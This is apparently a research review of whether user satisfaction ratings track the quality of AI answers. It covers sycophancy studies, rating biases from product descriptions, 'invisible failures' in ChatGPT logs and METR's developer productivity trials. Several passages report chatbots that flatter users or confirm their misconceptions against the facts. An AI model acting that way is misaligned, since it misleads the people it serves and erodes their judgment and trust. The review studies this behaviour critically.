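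The email task could have been more informative, because email quality can be graded. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the baseline, but final scores did not differ detectably between personas. The data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 points for the objective persona over the baseline. Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy for some participants; 64% described their written English as advanced. The procedure also included no satisfaction survey, so there are no ratings to compare with the grades.

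The study shows that a company choosing among these personas by user satisfaction would reject the one that was best at sticking to correct answers. This is a serious problem with using satisfaction to select models, and it arises even if every participant judged their own conversation perfectly. The result is not evidence that anyone mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

### Separating tone from agreement

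A better test varies tone and agreement separately. Sun and Wang (2025) did this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either took the user's side or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the user or kept a neutral tone.

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem more authentic only when it did not also flatter them. In a neutral tone, the chatbot that agreed scored 4.09 out of 7 for authenticity and the balanced one scored 3.71. When the chatbots added praise, the one that agreed scored 3.55 and the balanced one scored 4.03. The effects on trust through authenticity followed the same pattern. If this finding holds, users may be able to discount obvious flattery but still be misled by an assistant that agrees with them in a measured, professional voice.

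The result is fragile, though, because participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot as barely more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81). Cheng and colleagues also varied style in their first experiment by rewriting replies to sound like a close friend. This had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and little effect on their ratings of the AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that friendliness alone doesn't explain why people like sycophantic chatbots. But neither included a blunt chatbot, which would be needed to explain the low ratings of Naveed and Fain's objective persona.

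Sun and Wang did not measure whether the chatbot's claims were true. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether users can tell good help from bad, because it collected ratings and results from the same task. Each of 24 novices worked on complex problems with two chatbots, one that confirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Their performance improved significantly only with the chatbot that corrected them. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% did not notice the sycophancy. Their ratings contained almost no information about which chatbot was worse, although they did not prefer the worse one. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

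Users sometimes notice when a chatbot agrees with them at the expense of the facts. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, participants given such a chatbot relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less after the task than before, while trust rose in the control group. Perhaps these participants could recognize the false answers, while Bo's novices shared the misconceptions that their chatbot was confirming. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, but users' ability to notice false agreement probably depends on what they already know.

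### A choice between three assistants

Most of these participants used only one chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people compare three chatbots. Each participant described a personal situation, discussed it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The AIs were labeled A, B and C in random order and had the same instructions about tone.

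The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it had given the most objective advice.

This is better evidence of a preference for agreement than a comparison with a hostile chatbot, because a neutral option was available and lost. It is weaker evidence of poor judgment. Participants were not asked who gave the best advice, and their reasons suggest that many would not have named the AI they chose. Wanting to go on talking to someone who understands you is compatible with knowing that a friend across town would give sounder advice. (The tones may not have been perfectly matched, either. To make the neutral AI neutral,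 the researchers used a second model call to remove any validating language, which may have left its replies a little cold.)

### Warning labels

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling users about sycophancy helps them judge sycophantic chatbots better. In the experiment, 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group's banner also included the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner included all of this and a statement that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

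The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two longer warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the intention to return by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The strongest warning also lowered ratings of the answers' quality. But participants felt just as understood, and the researchers found no reliable change in how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

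The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The changes in perception were small, and the data are consistent with the two longer warnings reducing how right people felt by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed a change as large as the one in trust. The result for repair is firmer, at least for the strongest warning, where the data are consistent with an improvement of at most about 0.09 standard deviations.

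Cheng and colleagues had found a similar split in their third experiment. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The replies were identical, but participants rated the supposedly human ones about 0.6 points higher for quality on the seven-point scale. The label did not detectably change how strongly sycophantic advice affected their view of the quarrel. A company that adds a warning might therefore see its ratings fall and conclude that users had become more careful, even though the advice still influenced them just as much.

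### Respect as a benefit

A defender of the high ratings can reply that feeling respected is valuable in itself. People who describe a painful quarrel often want someone to listen, and a chatbot that makes them feel heard gives them part of what they want. Respect can also be useful, since a person who feels insulted by an accurate correction may ignore it. On this view, participants who gave Naveed and Fain's objective persona a lower satisfaction score were reporting a real defect, because it was instructed to be respectful and many of them didn't find it respectful enough.

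This is a good reply to anyone who treats all of the extra satisfaction as error, but it is a weaker defense of sycophancy, because an assistant can be courteous without telling people that they are right. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those with a sycophantic AI felt more understood by it and better after their conversations than those with a neutral one. They did not feel more understood by other people, and they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference is small, but it counts against the claim that a sycophantic AI is good company.

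Researchers can start to separate the effects of respect and accuracy on ratings by asking about each one. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated the kinds of support they had received from a sycophantic or a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored higher for emotional support and for making people feel valued, but the two had no detectable difference in scores for practical advice and new perspectives. A single question about satisfaction would have combined these kinds of support. Asking how "helpful" a conversation was may also combine them, since participants in the three-week experiment rated conversations with the sycophantic AI as more helpful.

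Separate questions are not enough when users can't see the errors. The novices in Bo's study, for example, gave both chatbots the same score for reliability. In such cases, researchers need tasks with known answers, and they need to vary independently whether the assistant is right, whether it agrees with the user and whether it is courteous. Some users must start with a correct belief and others with a mistaken one, because an assistant that always agrees is right whenever the user is.

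Suppose that in such an experiment, averaged over agreement and disagreement, courteous answers score 4.6 when they are right and 4.5 when they are wrong, and curt answers score 3.8 and 3.7. Courtesy then adds 0.8 points and correctness adds 0.1. The company would have good reason to keep its assistant polite, but a satisfaction score of 4.5 would be almost no evidence that the answers were right. None of the experiments above tested every combination of agreement, courtesy and correctness, so nobody yet knows the real numbers.

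## Users whose ratings followed the product description

In the experiments on sycophancy, researchers changed how a chatbot behaved and measured the effect on ratings. Ratings can also change when only the chatbot's description does. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. They conclude that people still rate what they were told about a model even after using it. The experiment clearly shows that the description changed what people expected, but less clearly that it still affected their ratings at the end.

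### Six models and three descriptions

The models came from two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, with a weak, a middling and a strong model in each. A landing page gave the model's name, its release year, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, alongside a comparison with the rest of the family. The chat window then connected the participant to a model that might not be the one on the page. The researchers paired every real model with every description:

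| Model served | Described as GPT-3.5 | Described as GPT-4 | Described as GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| GPT-4 | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| GPT-5 | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

The Claude half of the experiment had the same layout, with Claude 3, 3.5 and 4. Each cell had nine participants, for a total of 54 oversold, 54 matched and 54 undersold participants.

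Everyone did three tasks with the chatbot, in the same order and for at least five minutes each. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and invented funny phrases for the letters BLMPF, CRTW and YOLD, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10.

Before and after the session, participants rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. After each task, they said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. They also rated how confident they were of doing each task well with the chatbot, both before and after the task. GPT-5 scored the quality of each finished piece from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how persuasive a message was, and the researchers averaged three scoring runs.

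### Quality, expectations and final ratings

The quality of the work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the tier of the model people had actually used. Each step up in the description, from undersold to matched to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Noise in the AI judge's scores can't explain this contrast, because it would shrink both figures in the same proportion. But the second figure's p-value of 0.276 implies a range from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the description may have had some effect on quality. The same image generator drew everyone's pictures, so the differences between models came from the messages and the acronyms.

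Before anyone used a model, the oversold group gave it 5.46 out of 7 for intelligence and the undersold group gave it 4.79. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. (In their account of the procedure, Morabito and colleagues place these first questionnaires before the landing page, in which case the page could not have caused the difference. A gap as large as the one for intelligence would rarely arise by chance between random groups, so the account is probably what's wrong.)

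After the session, the oversold group's ratings had fallen, the undersold group's had risen, and the matched group's had slipped a little. The researchers present this as evidence that the description has a lasting effect, but the same pattern would appear if the description had stopped mattering. For example, if all three groups finished at 5.2 for intelligence, the oversold group would have dropped by 0.26, the matched group, which started at 5.33, would have dropped by 0.13, and the undersold group would have gained 0.41.

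The final ratings would answer the question, but the paper doesn't tabulate or test them by group, and its two descriptions of them conflict. According to one, the original gap between the groups narrowed but didn't close, which would mean that users who were oversold the product still rated it higher. According to the other, they ended up rating it lower than the other users did.

The table above shows another difficulty in comparing the groups. Two thirds of the oversold participants used the weakest model in the family, while two thirds of the undersold participants used the strongest. On the acronym task, oversold users sent more messages than undersold users, and shorter ones. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but people also send "try again" more often when a model's output isn't funny. If undersold users did finish with the higher opinion, they may simply have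 noticed that their model was good. A fair test of discrimination would compare the final ratings of strong and weak models among people who had read the same description.

*From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that expectations can still affect ratings after people see the output. It used introductory statements to raise or lower expectations in two experiments with a total sample of 1,260. Higher expectations led people to rate suggestions of equal quality more favorably, and language models asked to judge the suggestions showed the same bias.

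### What predicted a change of opinion

Morabito and colleagues also looked at which participants changed their minds about the model. They ran a separate regression for each of three possible predictors and standardized all variables, so each coefficient is in effect a correlation.

| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
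| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in self-confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two coefficients for quality were not significant, but the other four were. At first glance, people revised their opinions based on how the session had felt, regardless of the quality of their work.

The comparison between the two kinds of predictor was uneven, however. Expectations, confidence and impressions are all self-reports from a single session, and a person in a good mood may score high on all of them. The researchers reply that the questions came at different times and used different scales, and that confidence concerns the user, not the model. But one confidence item reads "I believe I succeeded at the message writing task using the chatbot", and the usefulness scale covers whether the chatbot improved people's chances of getting their work done successfully. Answers to the two should correlate.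 The quality scores did not come from the users' self-reports, so they lacked this advantage, and they were also noisy.

### How noise could hide a link with quality

To check the AI judge, three members of the research group rated 54 pieces of work from each task without knowing the model or description behind each one. The ratings from any two of them correlated at 0.30 on average. The AI judge's ratings also correlated at 0.30 with the average of the three. Morabito and colleagues infer that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves.

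That comparison makes the AI judge look better than it should, because an average of three raters is less noisy than any one of them. Given how averaging reduces noise, a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate with the average at about 0.39 for messages and 0.33 for acronyms. The AI judge's correlations were 0.17 and 0.16. It did well only on the pictures, where the models hardly differed. These figures are rough, with 54 pieces per task, but they suggest the quality scores could contain considerable error.

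The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this problem in 1904. Think of a noisy score as a true value plus random error. The error has nothing to do with the other variable, so it doesn't help the two to rise and fall together, but it does spread the scores out. A correlation measures joint movement relative to spread, so the error makes it smaller. Spearman's formula reverses the shrinkage:

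true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variance that is not noise. Suppose that the quality scores have a reliability of 0.3 and, for simplicity, that the change in impressions has no noise at all. The square root of 0.3 is about 0.55, so the coefficient of 0.11 for intelligence becomes 0.20. The coefficient of −0.01 for usefulness becomes −0.02, which is still nothing. (Allowing for noise in the impressions would enlarge every number in the table by the same factor, so it would not change the comparison between predictors.)

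The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and agreement between a judge and some raters is not the same as the reliability of the judge's scores. The corrected coefficient for intelligence would be 0.14 if the reliability were 0.6 and 0.28 if it were 0.15.

The correction also doesn't turn a null result into a positive one, because it enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate. With 162 participants, the observed 0.11 for rated intelligence is compatible with anything from about −0.05 to 0.26. After correction, the range is −0.08 to 0.47, and its upper end nearly reaches the coefficients for expectations. For rated usefulness, the corrected range is about −0.30 to 0.26. A strong link between quality and rated usefulness therefore looks unlikely, but the estimate for rated intelligence is too imprecise to show much.

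Participants seem to have had some idea of how well they had done. Those who produced better work gained slightly more confidence, with a correlation of 0.21, or about 0.38 after the same correction. Good output may have improved some opinions indirectly, by making people feel capable. Each regression contained only one predictor, so the analysis can't separate that route from the others or show whether confidence and met expectations contributed independently.

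### An AI label on an ordinary mouse

In a laboratory study of a simpler product, a false description raised expectations but then had little visible effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students each clicked on targets with an office mouse in three rounds: once with the plain mouse, once with supposed AI that predicted their movements, and once with supposed AI that read their heart rate and sweat through a sensor under the other hand. The mouse worked the same way in every round. None of the students suspected a trick when the researchers asked them at the end.

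The task relied on Fitts' law, a well-tested formula for how long people take to hit a target. A target at distance D with width W has a difficulty of log₂(2D ÷ W) bits, so small, distant targets are harder. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives throughput, a single measure of speed and accuracy.

Students expected to do much better with AI, rating their expected performance at about 5.6 out of 7 for both AI versions and 3.6 for the plain mouse. But their throughput did not differ significantly, at 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the AI versions, and neither did their workload ratings. They rated usability at 83 out of 100 for both the plain mouse and the predictive version, but 73 for the version with the sensor. One statistical test found a significant difference in usability (p = 0.02), but a test better suited to the data did not (p = 0.10).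 If the drop is real, it may be because keeping a hand on the sensor was a nuisance.

von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity protected the later ratings, since everyone knows what a mouse feels like. The feedback was also immediate, because a click either lands on the target or doesn't, whereas nobody can look up whether an acronym is funny. But clear feedback can't be the whole explanation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), 75 people solved word puzzles with and without a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the difficulty to their stress. They solved 61% both times and still rated their performance higher with the AI afterwards.

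The choice of question may matter more. The puzzle solvers judged how well they had done compared with the other condition, which is close to judging whether the AI had worked. Neither their workload ratings nor the students' improved. In interviews, several students called the predictive mouse smoother or faster, although their questionnaires showed no benefit. A label might therefore affect people's opinion of a product more easily than their report of how hard they worked. But the workload questionnaire also included an item on the students' own performance, and it showed no difference.

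The researchers also used a sample of only 28 students, chosen to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. Their results contradict those of Morabito and colleagues less directly than the two titles suggest. In both studies, the description raised expectations but had no detectable effect on performance, and only the mouse study tested whether ratings still differed at the end.

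### Hiding the name and measuring the expectation

Morabito and colleagues recommend that anyone who relies on user ratings either hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations and adjust for them. They extend the warning to public leaderboards based on votes, although their own participants saw a model's name and never chose between two answers.

Hiding a product's name from raters, known as blinding, keeps its reputation from influencing their ratings. Both human raters and language models acting as judges need it. *Label Effects* (2026) found through eye tracking that people rely heavily on a source label when deciding how far to trust a text, and that model judges gave the label denser attention than the content. Blinding fails when users can recognize a model from its style, as Morabito and colleagues point out. It is also impractical for much of what companies want to know,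 because a person who opens ChatGPT knows whose product it is. A company can still conceal which of two versions a user has received, but the user will still have expectations of the brand and of AI in general.

Those general expectations are hard to talk people out of. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), researchers told participants to expect poor results from a fake AI, but the participants still worked faster and performed better when they believed they had its help. A cautious product description may therefore not make users' expectations neutral.

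The alternative is to ask users beforehand what they expect and adjust their ratings statistically for the answers. This works with a branded product, but a short questionnaire is a noisy measure of expectations, so the adjustment removes only part of the bias. In the experiment, the description had no connection with the model behind it, but in the market a good model usually has a good reputation. If people expect more from a model because it is better, adjusting for expectations will also subtract some of its real advantage. Randomizing the descriptions avoids this, but a company can hardly mislead half its customers about which model they bought.

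## Failed conversations in which the user did not complain

Most users never rate an answer, so a company may search its conversation logs for complaints and assume that users who didn't complain were satisfied. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tested how many failures this method misses. They studied 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

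AI annotators labeled 62,557 of these conversations as failures. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong; in 12% the user did, and 9% were mixed. Potts and Sudhof call the silent cases "invisible failures" and conclude that a company relying on complaints will miss most failures.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 79% figure is hard to interpret because users can notice a failure and not complain, and because AI models labeled the failures.

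### Eight kinds of failure

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, which can overlap. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it | A user asks when a museum closes and gets the wrong time, stated as fact |
| Silent mismatch | The answer is competent but serves a different goal | A user who wants a refund for a train ticket learns how to exchange it |
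| Drift | The answer or conversation loses its connection with the request | A request for a 50-word biography produces a page of career advice |
| Death spiral | The AI keeps producing much the same output | A user asks three times for a shorter title and gets three long ones |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | A tax deadline moves from April to June between two messages |
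| Walkaway | The user stops writing with the problem unsolved | A user whose printer still doesn't work ignores the last suggestion |
| Partial recovery | The AI repairs only some of the damage | A corrected household budget adds up but still omits the rent |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet and no other type fits | A joke for a wedding speech is on topic and not funny |

In an earlier version of the paper, drift was the most common type, followed by the confidence trap. One conversation from its appendix shows how hard it is to tell from a transcript whether a user accepted an answer. A user asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT said Baltimore and, in reply to a second question, said the city had 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, for which ChatGPT said 492, and asked again which city had the most. This time ChatGPT said Chicago. The AI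 annotator called this a confidence trap, in which, by definition, the user accepts the false answer. But the user seems to have doubted the first answer and checked it, without ever saying that it was wrong.

### Conversations with only one message

In about 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. A user who leaves after a bad answer produces the same transcript as one who leaves after a good answer, so nearly every failure in these conversations will count as invisible.

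In longer conversations, the invisible share falls to 50%. This is consistent with the overall figure of 79% if 58% of all failures came from single-message conversations and all of those were invisible (0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%). The overall figure may therefore depend heavily on how many people in WildChat sent only one message.

The figure for longer conversations is probably a biased estimate of how often users stay silent, too. People often write a second message because the first answer needs fixing, so complaints are probably more common in these conversations than they would be if every user had to reply.

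### How many conversations failed

The number of failures depends on how failure is defined. The earlier version of the paper counted conversations in which the AI did not accomplish what the user had asked, and found failures in 18% of 168,563 WildChat conversations. The revised version counts any conversation with an indicator of failure, and finds failures in 63%. The share of failures in which the user did not complain hardly changed, at 78% and 79%. This only weakly supports the finding, because single-message conversations dominate WildChat under either definition. The looser definition also includes smaller flaws, which users have less reason to complain about.

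Many of the failures may also be near-duplicates. In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof found that WildChat users had pasted in variations of the same viral template, which asked ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The results often did not match what the user had specified. These conversations made up 4,335 of the roughly 27,000 in their sample. All of them dated from before October 2024, and they accounted for about a quarter of the sample from those months. If the share is similar among the 100,000 conversations, thousands of the failures come from this one template.

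Potts and Sudhof removed these conversations and another unusual batch, from a chat agent in an online game, and found failures in 33% of the rest. Newer models may account for part of the difference from 63%, since the follow-up sample runs to July 2025.

When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 single-message prompts again, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. In the earlier version of the paper, they had asked Claude Opus whether the problems behind a sample of failures would persist in a more capable model, and it predicted that 94% of them probably or definitely would. The samples and definitions differ, so the new answers don't test that prediction directly, but a fall of more than three quarters makes it look much too pessimistic.

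Most of the failures that remained were still invisible. This is no evidence about users' judgment, however, because no user read the new answers.

### What silence can mean

A user who leaves a conversation may have given up or got what they needed. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, found that messages of thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange, while complaints were among the strongest predictors that a student would stop engaging. The end of a conversation is therefore weak evidence of either success or failure.

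Even when users write again, it is hard to tell from their words how they feel. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, had the users' own reports, which Potts and Sudhof lacked. In 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The researchers tested whether models could identify which of 824 user messages came straight after such an answer.

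The researchers scored each model by how many of the messages it ranked as most suspicious had followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over shorter and longer lists. Random ranking would score 17.8%, the share of all messages that followed such an answer. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it read only the user's message, and the best model the researchers trained for the task scored about 33%. Both models did better than chance, but neither would be much use for finding unhappy users.

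Some of the messages show why. After ChatGPT wrote an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, one user marked it as dissatisfying and replied "SHORTER". A Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television program but did not mark the answer at all. The dataset is small and can't show how people felt when they left without replying, but it casts doubt on any method that infers satisfaction from text.

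In many invisible failures, the user probably knew the answer was bad and moved on. Such a user judged the output correctly, but the log doesn't record that judgment. In other cases, the annotator may have seen a failure where the user saw none, for instance because the user wanted only one sentence from a rambling answer. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their labels reflect the annotators' judgment and not the users' satisfaction. To get evidence that users missed an error, researchers must ask them what they believed or watch what they do with the answer.

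### Agreement from a shared summary

In the revised method, three AI models each read a conversation and list signals of its quality, such as a factual error or a user repeating a request. They follow instructions that the models developed over several rounds with guidance from Potts and Sudhof. Another model then uses the signals to decide whether the conversation failed, whether the failure was visible and which types apply.

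Potts and Sudhof chose this method after comparing two ways of presenting the conversations to a pair of AI annotators. The annotators' kappa for whether a conversation had failed was 0.62 when they read the transcripts and 0.84 when they read only a shared summary of the signals. For the walkaway, kappa rose from 0.16 to 0.81.

A shared summary can raise agreement between annotators without making their labels more accurate. Suppose that half of all conversations fail, and that two annotators who read the transcripts are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of conversations, and their kappa is 0.64. Now suppose both get the same summary, which points to the right verdict 85% of the time, and each independently follows it 96% of the time. Because both usually follow the summary even when it is wrong, they now agree on 92% of conversations and their kappa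 is 0.85, but each is right only 82% of the time.

The summary could also have improved the labels, since three models may catch an error that a single annotator would overlook. If the summary pointed to the right verdict 95% of the time, each annotator would be right 91% of the time, slightly more often than with the transcripts. Their kappa would still be 0.85. So kappa could have risen from 0.62 to 0.84 whether the labels got better or worse.

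To identify a walkaway, an annotator must decide whether a user who stopped writing had given up. Two models that read the same transcripts barely agreed on this beyond chance, though some of the disagreement may be an effect of rarity, which lowers kappa. Two annotators can easily agree that the user walked away if the summary they read lists "user abandonment" among its signals. But the models made the difficult judgment when they wrote the summary, and the kappa of 0.81 does not measure how reliable they were at that stage. To measure that as well, researchers would have to produce two summaries of each conversation independently and give one to each annotator.

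### The missing comparison with human labels

The paper's appendices report agreement between AI annotators but no figures for agreement with human labels. For the earlier version, Potts and Sudhof adjusted their AI annotator using 60 transcripts they had reviewed by hand. Each then read another 100 transcripts alongside the AI's analysis and judged the labels to be of high quality. This is a reasonable way to catch gross errors, but reading a plausible explanation of why a conversation failed makes a reviewer less likely to conclude that it went fine. Claude Opus later confirmed 93% of a sample of failures, but this too is agreement between AI models.

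Human labels would take a lot of work and might not settle the matter. Potts and Sudhof point out that properly reviewing a single transcript can take extensive research, especially when it involves complicated code. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on a large study of ChatGPT use, reports that human annotators who judged the quality of interactions in 149 WildChat conversations agreed with a kappa of only 0.13. A useful human check would need readers with relevant expertise who label the conversations before seeing the AI's verdict.

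Potts and Sudhof both work at Bigspin AI. TWiT's *Can Your AI Be Failing Silently?* describes it as a company that analyzes conversations to find failures of this kind. Bigspin AI stands to gain if other companies believe that complaints miss most problems. Potts and Sudhof have published their code and data, so others can repeat the labeling.

### Users who push back

In the follow-up, Potts and Sudhof studied which users complain. An AI annotator rated each user's fluency with AI as minimal, low, moderate or high, based on behavior such as refining a request over several turns or questioning an answer. The most fluent users encountered more failures than the least fluent, but far fewer of their failures were invisible. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

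| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of these failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 21 | 14 |
| Failures with some visible sign per 100 conversations | 3 | 50 |

A company that relied on complaints would overestimate how well it serves its least fluent users. The most fluent users showed signs of a problem about 14 times as often as the least fluent, but their conversations failed less than three times as often. They also brought harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. After adjustment for complexity, length and subject, each step up in fluency was associated with 12% higher odds of a conversation without failures and about twice the odds that a failure was visible.

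The second of these results is partly circular. The annotator inferred fluency from the same transcripts in which it looked for complaints, and passive acceptance was the strongest single indicator of the two lower fluency levels. Objecting to a bad answer therefore makes a user look more fluent. A separate test of skill, taken before the conversations, would remove this circularity. The study also compares different conversations rather than following people as they gain experience, so it can't show that a person who learns to use AI will notice more errors.

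Potts and Sudhof recommend that designers encourage users to question and refine answers, and accept that this may make people less satisfied in the moment. If they are right, a product could improve while its satisfaction ratings fall and complaints about it rise.

### Complaints about code

Complaints also depend on the subject. Potts and Sudhof found that, of the ten most common subject areas in the earlier analysis of WildChat, only software development was strongly associated with visible failures. They suggest that code is easy to verify, and that many of the people who ask for it are experts who notice mistakes and point them out. A faulty program may crash and print an error message that the user can paste into the chat, but nothing similar alerts the user to an invented quotation in an essay.

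Programmers may also have longer conversations, which would give them more chances to complain, and the comparison does not adjust for length. The association means only that visible failures are more common in coding conversations than the size of the category would suggest, not that most complaints concern code. Still, a company that receives many complaints about its assistant's code and few about its travel advice has little reason to think the travel advice is better.

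## Workers who misjudged how much AI had helped them

Programmers can notice that an AI's code is wrong and still misjudge how much time the AI has saved them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced software developers, who could use AI on some tasks but not on others. Afterwards the developers believed AI had made them faster, but their time records showed it had slowed them down.

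### How the trial measured speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited developers who had each worked on a large open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, for five years on average. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours per task.

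On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool or none, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers who noticed that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it, so Becker and colleagues list overoptimism among the likely causes of the slowdown.

The developers reported their own working time, including any changes they made after a colleague had reviewed the code. For tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings implied a slowdown of 25% and the self-reports 24%, so bad timekeeping doesn't explain the result. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers fitted this equation:

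log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and the change in time is e^β − 1. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers had also expected those tasks to be slightly harder. The equation corrects for this and gives an increase of 19%.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed |
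|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured time | +19% |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later thought they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%. Even if the slowdown were only 2%, their later estimate would be off by 22 percentage points, so the evidence that they misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

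The mistake is understandable because nobody did the same task twice, and each developer had only about 15 tasks, of very different lengths. A person could carefully study a log of those tasks and still miss a 19% difference.

The developers' forecasts were also better than the averages suggest, because they had some idea of which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they had expected to save less. But they were too optimistic about nearly all the tasks.

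AI can also change more than the time a task takes. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have done more within each task, but the difference was not statistically significant and longer code is not necessarily better. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. A developer may reasonably keep using a tool that slows them down if it makes the work easier, but they would still be wrong to report that it sped them up.

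### Newer tools and harder measurements

The 2025 slowdown does not describe current AI tools. Even then, Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to unfamiliar code or small new projects, where AI might help much more. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

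These figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. A participant in the first trial, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, had also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

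Measuring time had also become harder, because some developers now worked on something else while an AI agent did the task and found it difficult to say how long the task had taken them. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This again suggests that developers could tell which tasks suited AI. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and reported no margins of error.

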